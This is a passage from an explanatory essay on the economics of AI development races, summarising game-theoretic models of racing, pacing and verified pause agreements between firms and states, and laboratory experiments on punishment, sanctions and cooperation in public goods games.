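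A stream of profit that grows at 2 per cent a year, discounted at 10 per cent, is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times the current year's profit. If the hazard (the chance of disaster per year) is the same anywhere above the threshold, it has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

Suppose net profit grows 5 per cent a year when both firms race, safety advances at 0.4 of full speed, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Joint pacing then brings growth of 2 per cent and is worth 12.5. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.05), where λ is the hazard. The two are equal when λ is 3 per cent, and above that joint pacing is better for both firms. The discount rate drops out of this comparison, because the threshold equals the three percentage points of growth that racing adds.

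That figure shows only which future the firms would choose if they could decide together. Fudenberg and Koh ask which futures can last when each firm decides for itself, and find two cut-offs.

The lower cut-off is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the same 3 per cent. Below it, only racing is an equilibrium. A firm on the threshold can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, so it won't choose pacing.

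The upper cut-off is (1 − *g*)α, which can't be calculated from the net growth figure of 5 per cent alone. If α is 10 per cent and β is 5 per cent, the upper cut-off is 6 per cent. If α is 15 per cent and β is 10 per cent, net growth is still 5 per cent, but the cut-off is 9 per cent. The cut-off depends on α but not β because a firm that slows down beside a racing rival gives up its own growth, while the rival's progress reduces its profits either way. Above the upper cut-off, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so universal racing is not an equilibrium. Between the cut-offs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

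| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest wait for safety that tied firms accept | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 16.7 | 12.5 | None | Only racing |
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 12.5 | None | Racing and pacing |
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 12.5 | 3.7 years | Racing and pacing |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 12.5 | 7.5 years | Only pacing |

*Values are multiples of current yearly profit for firms that start on the threshold, calculated from the formulas of Fudenberg and Koh with α = 10 per cent, β = 5 per cent, g = 0.4 and a discount rate of 10 per cent.*

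The column on waiting matters if the firms have already overshot the threshold. At a hazard of 5 per cent, two evenly matched firms will pause together if safety needs less than about 3.7 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they would rather keep racing despite the danger. So firms that could once have paced may lose the chance by racing for too long.

### The region where expectations decide

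Inside the middle region, both firms would gain if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold. If it expects its rival to race forever, slowing down gives it, at best, a safe period until the rival catches up. This is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away. The leader therefore gives up the safe period for a gain of about 1.5 per cent. If it expected the rival to pace after drawing level, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

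The two cases differ only in what the leader expects of its rival, so a credible announcement might achieve the same result as a sanction. We can't learn from the model whether real firms would believe such an announcement.

The width of the middle region is (1 − *g*)β. The more one firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of dangers over which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In this model, stronger commercial rivalry therefore widens the range in which mistrust can cause racing, which makes it somewhat harder to attribute racing to only one of the two.

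Faster safety progress helps, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. Raising *g* from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the cut-offs from 3 and 6 per cent to 1 and 2 per cent. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, universal racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety comes to full speed. They also fix the speed of safety in advance, which leaves out one of the better reasons to slow down, that a firm could speed up safety by moving researchers into it.

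Hiding new models until release makes pacing harder only when the level of danger is between the lower and upper cut-offs. In that range, pacing can last only if models aren't hidden for too long. Below the lower cut-off, pacing is impossible even if models aren't hidden, and above the upper one, it can last however long they are hidden.

With the numbers in the table, this is about 12.5 years at a hazard of 5 per cent but only 2.2 years at 3.5 per cent. Hidden progress is therefore most damaging when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Growth of 5 per cent is slow for this industry, and if every rate in the calculation were ten times as high, the 2.2 years would become less than three months.

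In this part of the model, hidden systems bring neither profit nor risk until they are released. If a system can cause a disaster from inside the laboratory, secrecy is worse than calculated.

### Deploying first, even at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He starts from the theory of real options, in which a firm can make an irreversible investment now or later. Uncertainty usually makes waiting valuable in this theory, because a firm that waits may avoid an expensive mistake. Tan argues that waiting loses this value if the mistake ruins everyone, including those who waited.

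In his model, one of two players deploys AGI first, and that ends the game. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a prize *V*, less any share *S* that goes to the follower. Otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so however bad the disaster, it gives neither player a reason to let the other lead.

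Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of deployment is 10, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, and the follower wins nothing. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000 for each player, the leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200, so leading is better. Leading is better than following whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only if it exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because players deploy there although they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a disaster were only 100, the region would end at 37.5. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the region without weakening the incentive to lead.

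Beliefs about the rival can make this worse. Suppose a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 80 per cent and the rival's with probability 70. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, going first is worth an extra 100 because it keeps the less careful rival from doing so. The player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the feared disaster, so of two players who each think they are safer than their rival, the one who fears a larger disaster races harder. Tan reads public remarks by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI as instances of this reasoning, though people say such things for many reasons.

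Tan compares only leading with following, and somebody deploys in both cases. If nobody deploys, each player in the example gets 0, which is much better than −130. Two players who could count on each other to wait would therefore both wait, so waiting is an equilibrium too. This makes the example a stag hunt, and Tan considers only the bad equilibrium.

Tan defends this by arguing that the race has already begun, so a player should treat its rival's acceleration as given. He says the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, describes the choice before a race starts. But a race that is under way shows only that the parties currently expect each other to race. Tan assumes those expectations could not change, while Fudenberg and Koh's middle region leaves open whether they could.

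He does establish that fear of a shared disaster won't by itself stop anyone who is convinced that a rival is about to deploy. He infers that a limited disaster, the "warning shot" that some people hope will lead to restraint, would do little unless it also changed the payoffs.

Tan offers two ways to change them. One is to make the leader post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to be twice *D* to match the full social cost, and he concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 49 per cent of it, nearly an equal split, for the players to wait as long as would be best for them jointly, or 40 per cent if a disaster cost 100.

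### Prize, reversibility and information

In both models, the parties are self-interested and a disaster hits them all. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also no better informed about the danger than Tan's players. The results differ mainly because winning has different consequences in each model.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind loses profits gradually, but it stays in business and may catch up. In Tan's model, the follower permanently gets roughly nothing. Competition between companies looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, as long as the company in second place keeps its customers. A government that expects AGI to bring military domination will think Tan's model describes its situation.

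The models also differ in which actions a party can reverse. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up again at any time, so each can respond to the other's breach. In Tan's model, deployment is final, so no response is possible. But irreversibility can also support restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, makes stopping irreversible. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, a firm left alone in the race would also want to stop, so the firm that stops first knows its rival will follow, and the rival can rely on the first firm not to restart.

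In the basic version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can always see each other's capability. But the players in Tan's model don't know how close their rival is to deployment, and he counts this uncertainty among the main causes of haste.

### How long an agreement can wait for its inspectors

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which a decisive lead is possible but takes months to build. A leading country and a follower agree to pause capability research. If one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, they return to an open race. Otherwise, the cheater breaks out and gains control. Gan sets the payoffs at 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for keeping the pause, 1 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. He says that no evidence guides the national values behind these payoffs.

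With these payoffs, inspectors need to catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time to remove the incentive to cheat. A country that cheats then expects 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by complying. This low threshold is encouraging about incentives but less so about safety, since a country that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three.

But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it started when the agreement did, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. As the time to detect cheating shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, and neither country will pay more for it than the pause is worth. With his assumed costs, the agreement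 reaches that limit in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32, while doubling it would keep the agreement from ever starting.

Agreement is harder between equally capable countries, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. An agreement between them can start only if a decisive lead takes at least 6.9 months to build. But if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, the pause becomes more valuable, and the agreement in the main example lasts until month 25.

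The risk of catastrophe makes an agreement worth having, but Gan also shows that too much risk can make the grim trigger fail. His main scenario implies an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level of risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than resume racing, even if it discovered cheating. Its threat to race is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research lowers that risk enough to make the threat credible by about month 6, and the agreement then holds until about month 10.

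### When it helps to see what the rival is doing

These models seem to contradict each other about transparency. Early disclosure supports pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, while public knowledge of capabilities usually raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tan expects verification to support pacing at some times and raise the danger at others. If inspectors confirm that the laggard is years from deployment, the leader can take its time over safety. But if they report that the leader is nearly ready, the laggard may launch an unsafe system first. Tan argues this informally rather than deriving it from his equations, and the laggard would need a system it could launch. He recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has less to fear.

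The effect of disclosing a violation depends on what the rival can still do about it. Suppose an inspector reports that a developer has broken a pacing agreement and is two months ahead. If a two-month lead isn't decisive, the rival can speed up and limit the damage, and a developer who foresees this has less reason to cheat. If the leader is two months from permanent control, the rival can only use the report to try to get there first. Disclosure is therefore safest well before anyone is close to a decisive system, but governments are likely to see the least need for it then.

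When the firms in *Racing to Ruin* suspect that a rival may never stop, faster news of what the rival is doing helps a firm that stops first and hopes the other will follow. But it undermines a plan to stop together on an agreed date, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. If we treat their unit of time as a year, stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium when news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, but so is racing for ever. If the news takes between about 7 and 28 months, in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster strikes, so improving the monitoring only this much would remove their one chance of stopping. Below about 7 months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first, and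 two rational firms are no longer certain to race for ever.

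## Experiments that keep the people and change the rules

Nobody knows the payoffs of the real AI race, but in a laboratory an experimenter can set the payoffs, change a rule and see how the same people respond.

### Twenty tokens each

Many of these experiments use the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who gave nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

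Each contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gives it up. A player therefore earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, whatever the others do, so players who care only about money should contribute nothing.

Real players start out more generous than that. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which players contributed 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in the early rounds. But by the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

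Selfishness only partly explains why contributions decline. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute, but a little less than others do. If each player gives 80 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will be down to about 1.3 by the tenth round, even though nobody set out to free ride. AI companies that each meant to be almost as careful as their rivals could likewise become less and less careful.

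### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students at the University of Zurich play this game for ten rounds as described and ten rounds with a right to punish. The order varied between groups. Forty students stayed in the same group of four throughout, while the other 72 joined a new random group each round.

In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

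Three punishment points are enough to make free riding unprofitable, because they cut a lone free rider's payoff from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 from cooperating. If the three contributors assign one point each, each ends with 23 tokens instead of 24. But a player who cares only about money won't give up even one token to punish a stranger. If everyone knows this, no one expects to be punished, so the right to punish should not change how much people contribute.

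In fact it changed a great deal.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

*Results of Fehr and Gächter.*

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of the students contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions changed as soon as punishment was added or removed. Groups that lost the right to punish contributed less in the next round, so ten rounds of cooperation had not made them keep cooperating once punishment was gone.

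Researchers compare such results across experiments with different scales using an effect size, usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. In the changing groups, punishment raised contributions by 7.8 tokens and the standard deviation was about 5.8, so the effect size is about 1.3. In the fixed groups it is about 1.6. Contributions don't quite follow a bell curve, because so many players give nothing, but if they did, an effect size of 1.3 would put the average player with punishment above roughly nine in ten players without it. An effect size doesn't measure whether a rule was worth its cost.

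Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target, so groups with the right to punish initially earned considerably less than groups without it. The fixed groups with this right earned more from the fourth round on, and the changing groups only in the last two rounds. By the last round, the gain from punishment was about 20 per cent in the fixed groups and 10 per cent in the changing ones.

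The two conditions also gave players different information. Without punishment, players saw only the group's total, so better information might explain some of punishment's apparent effect. This is unlikely, because Fehr and Gächter (1999) report in the working paper behind the article that showing individual contributions without allowing punishment leaves contributions unchanged or slightly lowers them.

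### Which minority decides

The results depended on the players' character as well as the rule. The same people contributed more than twice as much under the new rule, but it worked only because some players were willing to lose money to punish free riders. In the changing groups, they did so despite having almost no prospect of meeting the same three people again. They had brought this willingness with them to the laboratory, but it had done little for cooperation until the rule let them act on it.

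Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model makes this more precise. When players cannot punish each other, a few selfish ones can ruin cooperation for a fair-minded majority, because the only way to respond to a free rider is to stop contributing too. With punishment, even a fair-minded minority can secure full cooperation. On this view, whether one reckless AI developer sets the pace for the others depends on whether they can respond in some way other than racing.

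For punishment to work, players need some agreement about what deserves it. In the fixed groups, students settled on full contribution as the standard, and a player who fell 14 or more tokens below the others' average lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. The changing groups never settled on a standard. In their last round with punishment, the most common contribution was 15 tokens, and only 14 per cent of players chose it. Although both had the same right to punish, contributions averaged 85 per cent in the fixed groups and 58 per cent in the changing groups.

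Players also sometimes punished people who had contributed more than average. In a questionnaire afterwards, the possible reasons included revenge and a wish to earn more than the others. Such punishment is more common in some societies than in others. A company might likewise use a safety rule to hurt a rival that is already careful.

### Can talk do the same?

Letting players talk is easier than setting up a punishment system. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, and nobody has to keep a promise made in a laboratory. In a prisoner's dilemma, talking should therefore make no difference if the players want only money.

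Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with a game in which players take from a shared resource instead of giving to it. They compared three arrangements: talk alone (once or repeatedly), repeated chances to sanction one another without talk, and a single conversation followed by repeated chances to sanction.

Without special rules, players in this kind of game earn far less than they could. Ostrom (1998) reports in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that players with 10 tokens to invest achieved 37 per cent of the maximum available. Players with 25 tokens could overuse the resource more, and they ended with a small loss (−3 per cent).

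In a paper subtitled "Self-Governance Is Possible", Ostrom and her co-authors argued that people can make credible promises without an outside authority to enforce them. In a later experiment at Arizona State and Indiana universities, also involving Ostrom, players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared stock. According to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), talking did more for cooperation than penalties did.

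Talk could help by explaining the game to players who have misunderstood it, showing who is willing to cooperate, and leading people to make promises that they then feel bound to keep. Schulman's hope that the AI employees' statement would create shared awareness is close to the second of these. But Fehr and Gächter point out that the players in the 1992 experiment stayed in the same groups and didn't know when the game would end. Keeping a promise could therefore earn players more in later rounds, as in the repeated games of the previous section, so we can't attribute all of their cooperation to a sense of obligation.

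### Would anyone choose to be punished?

In these experiments the researchers imposed the rule, but developers and states would have to accept one, and they might prefer not to. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment on whether people will accept a rule when they have a choice. Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach first published the experiment in 2006.

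The 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each person chose between a community with sanctions and one without, and then played a public goods game with whoever in their group had made the same choice. In the community with sanctions, a player could spend one token to take three tokens from another player or to give another player one.

Only 37 per cent chose sanctions in the first round, and they earned less on average than those who didn't, 38.1 compared with 44.4. Free riders had particularly good reason to avoid sanctions, since they earned 49.7 without them and 30.2 with them. But as more free riders joined the community without sanctions, there were fewer contributions to share. From the fifth round, players who contributed a lot under sanctions earned more than free riders without them. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen sanctions.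 Over the whole experiment, members of the sanctioning community contributed 91 per cent of their tokens, compared with 14 per cent in the other.

Some of that difference is self-selection, because the people who chose sanctions at the start were already more generous. The people who moved between communities provide better evidence. Of those who moved into the sanctioning community, 80 per cent raised their contribution from one round to the next, and 27 per cent went from giving nothing to giving everything. Of those who moved out, 71 per cent cut their contribution. This evidence is also imperfect because they chose when to move, but their characters are unlikely to have changed between two rounds.

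Again a minority started the cooperation. From the beginning, at least 15.5 per cent of the participants contributed a lot and paid to punish others. Once nearly everybody cooperated, there was little left to punish, and in the last ten rounds contributors who punished earned only 1.3 per cent less than contributors who didn't.

A follow-up experiment tested rewards and punishments separately. Punishment alone did as well as the two together, but in a community with only rewards, contributions started well and then fell to a rather low level. Gürerk's explanation is that players mostly reward those who already cooperate and must keep paying to do so, while a threat of punishment costs nothing when it works. In another follow-up, participants learned beforehand how earlier groups had fared. They were less reluctant to join the community with punishment and reached full cooperation sooner,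 so some of the original reluctance probably came from misjudging how that community would fare.

These findings come from a small sample of 84 people in one laboratory. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the main experiment as closely as possible with 1,008 people in seven European countries.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
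|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

*Results in the last round, from Lo Iacono and colleagues.*

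In five of the seven laboratories, the result met every criterion that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, earnings were not reliably higher with sanctions. Averaged over all seven, 85 per cent of participants ended up choosing sanctions, and they earned about 14 per cent more than those who didn't. The initial reluctance was mostly absent, since more than half chose sanctions in the first round in every laboratory. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn that the original numbers, such as three tokens lost for each token spent, were rather arbitrary, and that the result may depend on them.

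A more serious difference for AI is that a developer outside a pacing agreement can take advantage of its members and harm them. It can overtake them while they hold back, and if it causes a disaster, they suffer too. The two communities in this experiment had separate projects, so a free rider outside the sanctioning community couldn't live off its members or harm them. The sanctioning community won because staying outside it became unprofitable, but racing outside an agreement could be very profitable.

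### A disaster with an unknown trigger

Adding a catastrophe to an ordinary public goods game can turn it from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each of the four players loses 15 tokens unless the group contributes at least 60. If the other three give 15 each, the fourth saves 9 tokens by giving nothing (the 15 kept, minus the 6 that contributing them would have returned) but triggers the loss of 15, so giving 15 is better. If the others give nothing, one player can't reach 60 alone, so giving nothing is best.

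If people know only that the loss from the disaster would be between 10 and 20, little changes, because even a loss of 10 is worse than giving up the 9.

But suppose the players know the loss is 15 and don't know the threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. Within that range, each token lowers the chance of disaster by only one fortieth, which is worth 15/40, or 0.375, to the player who gives it. The token costs that player 0.6 after its return from the project, so each player does better to give nothing, even though the group would gain from every token. The players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the expected threshold and the loss are unchanged.

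| Threshold | Loss to each player | Best for a self-interested player |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 15 | Give 15, if the others do |
| Exactly 60 | Between 10 and 20 | Give 15, if the others do |
| Between 40 and 80 | 15 | Give nothing |
| Between 50 and 70 | 15 | Give 17.5, if the others do |
| Between 40 and 80 | 30 | Give 20, if the others do |

*Calculated for four players with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token.*

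This is why knowing where a threshold lies can matter more than the size of the loss. When players know the threshold, each player's contribution can decide whether the group reaches it. When they are uncertain, each token reduces the chance of the loss only slightly. A large enough loss can make up for that, as the last row of the table shows, but halving the uncertainty about the threshold works just as well as doubling the loss.

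The calculation assumes that players care only about their own earnings, but Fehr and Gächter's students gave far more than that assumption predicts once they could punish each other. A group that can punish might therefore do better than the table suggests, even when the threshold is uncertain. The uncertainty is still a problem for AI, because real developers disagree about whether they are anywhere near the safety threshold, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where it is and can advance along it. Research that shows which capabilities are dangerous might do more for an agreement than another warning about how terrible a disaster would be.

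### From students to developers

The students in Fehr and Gächter's study earned about $32 on average for two hours, including a show-up fee. Larger stakes would raise both the temptation to cheat and the pain of punishment, so it's unclear how they would change the results. A chief executive also answers to investors and employees, and may find it harder than a student to give up money on principle.

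A bigger problem is that a developer's spending on safety is harder to see and measure than a player's contribution. In the games with punishment, the computer showed every player's exact contribution as soon as everyone had chosen, so players knew whom to punish and by how much. A rival that punishes a developer on a false suspicion may start the race that the punishment was meant to prevent.

The experimenter also enforced the rules for free. When a student assigned a punishment point, the computer deducted the tokens, and the target could not contest the decision, refuse to pay or find out who was responsible. Outside the laboratory, enforcement needs money and staff. Ostrom describes how many developing countries nationalised their forests and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local users' rules lost their legal force, but the governments couldn't afford to monitor the resources, so in practice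 anyone could take what they liked. A rule against racing that no inspectors enforced might do similar damage if it displaced informal restraint.

Finally, the students had time to learn. Punishment took three rounds to pay for itself in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, and in Valencia the sanctioning community took more than ten rounds to reliably earn more than the other community. Groups could recover from those early losses because every round began with 20 new tokens. AI developers may not be able to recover if early free riding causes a catastrophe.

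## Experiments that keep the rules and compare the people

In the experiments on punishment, people facing the same rule behaved very differently. To find out why, researchers measure people's dispositions and then watch how they play. The results are harder to interpret than those from experiments that change the rules, because researchers can't randomly assign dispositions the way they can assign rules.

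### Dividing money with a stranger

A common measure is social value orientation, which is how a person weighs their own gains against someone else's. Researchers infer it from the way people divide money with a stranger. For example, someone might choose between these options:

- 50 for themselves and 50 for the stranger
- 60 for themselves and 30 for the stranger
- 50 for themselves and 10 for the stranger

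An individualist cares only about their own money and takes the 60. A prosocial person, meaning someone who values each unit the stranger gains at more than half a unit of their own, prefers the equal split. Only a competitor would choose the last option, giving up 10 to leave the stranger 20 worse off. These three types correspond to the selfish baker, the kind baker and the baker who enjoys a neighbour's losses.

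A simpler measure is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, gave people $6 to divide. 45 per cent gave something away, and the average gift was $1.07. Other researchers have found that people who give more in this game also give more to charity and more often return money that reaches them in a misaddressed envelope, so the game seems to reflect how people behave outside the lab.

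Trust scales ask people how much they agree with general statements, such as "most people can be trusted." Of four studies that Dreber and colleagues cite, two found that the answers predict how people play and two found that they don't. The results may be mixed because trust in strangers generally is a poor guide to what someone expects of three particular players in a given game.

### What would you give if the others gave ten?

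Someone who gives nothing in a public goods game may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect nothing from the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They had 44 students in Zurich play the four-player game once, with 20 tokens each. Each student chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens.

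A die roll picked one player in each group whose table would count. The computer averaged the other three players' contributions and contributed the amount that player's table listed for that average. Any entry could therefore cost real money, and nobody could gain from building a reputation. Because each entry was for a given average contribution by the others, the answers show what a student wants to contribute rather than what they expect others to do.

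| Type | Students | Entries in the table | Average ordinary contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Rise with the others' average | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Always 0 | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Rise up to about 10, then fall | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 (7%) | No clear pattern, or always 1 | 12.7 |

*Results of Fischbacher and colleagues.*

Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 12 per cent of the entries in this group were above the others' average. This shortfall makes contributions decline over repeated rounds.

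If 30 per cent of people are free riders, about half of randomly chosen pairs will contain none, compared with about a quarter of groups of four and 3 per cent of groups of ten. So a group, especially a large one, can easily contain a free rider even though most people are willing to cooperate. These figures are rough, because with a sample of 44 students the true share of free riders could be anywhere from about 18 to 44 per cent. We also don't know the share among people who run AI companies, who weren't chosen at random.

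### Orientation and punishment on one scale

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled experiments that measured both orientation and cooperation. The average correlation between the two was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.39 when participants played for imaginary money and 0.23 when they played for real money. The lower figure is the better guide to companies and governments, because participants give up nothing when they are generous with imaginary money.

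A correlation can be converted into the effect size used earlier for punishment, or into shares of people. If half the population is prosocial and half the population cooperates, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 62 per cent of prosocial people cooperate, compared with 38 per cent of everyone else.

| What differs | Correlation | Effect size | Share who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, imaginary money | 0.39 | 0.85 | 70% against 30% |
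| Orientation, real money | 0.23 | 0.47 | 62% against 38% |
| Punishment, changing groups | 0.54 | 1.3 | 77% against 23% |
| Punishment, fixed groups | 0.62 | 1.6 | 81% against 19% |

*Calculated from the results of Balliet and colleagues (orientation) and Fehr and Gächter (punishment), assuming two equal groups and an overall cooperation rate of one half.*

On these figures, punishment made roughly three times as much difference as orientation did when the money was real. But the comparison somewhat favors punishment, because its figures come from a single successful experiment, while those for orientation are averages over many. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange note in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* that researchers disagree about how well rewards and punishments work.

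As with the bakers' fine, the size of each effect also depends on how large a difference the researchers tested. If the heads of AI companies differ from each other more than students do, their character may matter more than it does in the table.

The comparison shows that a strong rule can change students' behaviour by more than the usual difference between a prosocial student and a selfish one. A rule also applies to everyone at once, whereas a company can replace only one chief executive at a time. But we can't use the figures to divide the blame between rules and people, because Fehr and Gächter's rule relied on some students' willingness to punish.

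Some of the link between social orientation and cooperation may come from beliefs about what others will do. Prosocial people tend to expect more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors do. Pletzer (2018) uses a meta-analysis to test whether people's motives shape their expectations and, through them, their behavior. To the extent that expectations drive behavior, better information about a rival could make a selfish person act more like a prosocial one without changing what that person wants.

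### When self-interest already favours cooperation

Character should matter less when even a selfish person gains by cooperating, as in a repeated game where a player who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, test this with pooled data from prisoner's dilemma experiments, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, another round followed with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor.

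People played several such games with different partners. In games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the share who cooperated in the opening round barely changed, from 51 per cent in their first game to 49 per cent in their seventh. In games where it couldn't, the share fell from 34 to 14 per cent. Experience therefore mainly reduced cooperation in games where it couldn't be an equilibrium.

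Dal Bó and Fréchette also looked for traits that predict who cooperates. In games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, risk aversion, intelligence, gender, economic training or psychological traits systematically affect it. For several of these traits they had only a few studies, sometimes just one, and the studies didn't always agree. In one experiment, for instance, people who scored high on an intelligence test learned to cooperate when the game was likely to continue, while people who scored low did not.

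The most direct evidence on altruism comes from Dreber and colleagues, who had 278 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas before the dictator game. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. When the partner gained only 3, defecting every time was the only equilibrium. In those sessions, people who gave money away in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often. In the other sessions the difference was 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

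This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The margins of error, about 1 to 31 points in the first case and −6 to 14 in the second, overlap a good deal. The difference between the two cases is statistically significant only after adjusting for individual characteristics such as age and gender. But the players' own accounts support the same conclusion. A large majority rated earning the most points in the long run as a more important reason for cooperating than helping their partner or doing the right thing.

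The 2009 meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since the link between orientation and cooperation was no weaker in repeated games than in single ones. The two findings may be compatible, because repetition alone doesn't give selfish players a reason to cooperate. If everyone knows that the tenth round is the last, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in it, so no reason to cooperate in the ninth to protect the tenth, and so on back to the first. Character could still affect cooperation in repeated games of that sort. Traits can affect play even in open-ended games. *Facing the Grim Truth*, which studies repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, links cognitive differences to how often people make mistakes, and other personal differences to a persistent bias towards cooperation.

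Traits explain little, yet half the players still defected when cooperation was an equilibrium. One reason is that cooperating is risky when the other player might defect. In the repeated race with risks of 20 and 30 per cent, a developer might face a rival that will either race in every round or be careful until someone else races. With a discount factor of 0.2, mutual care is an equilibrium, but the developer should be careful only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that its rival is the careful type. That threshold falls to 42 per cent at a discount factor of 0.5 and to 6 per cent at 0.9.

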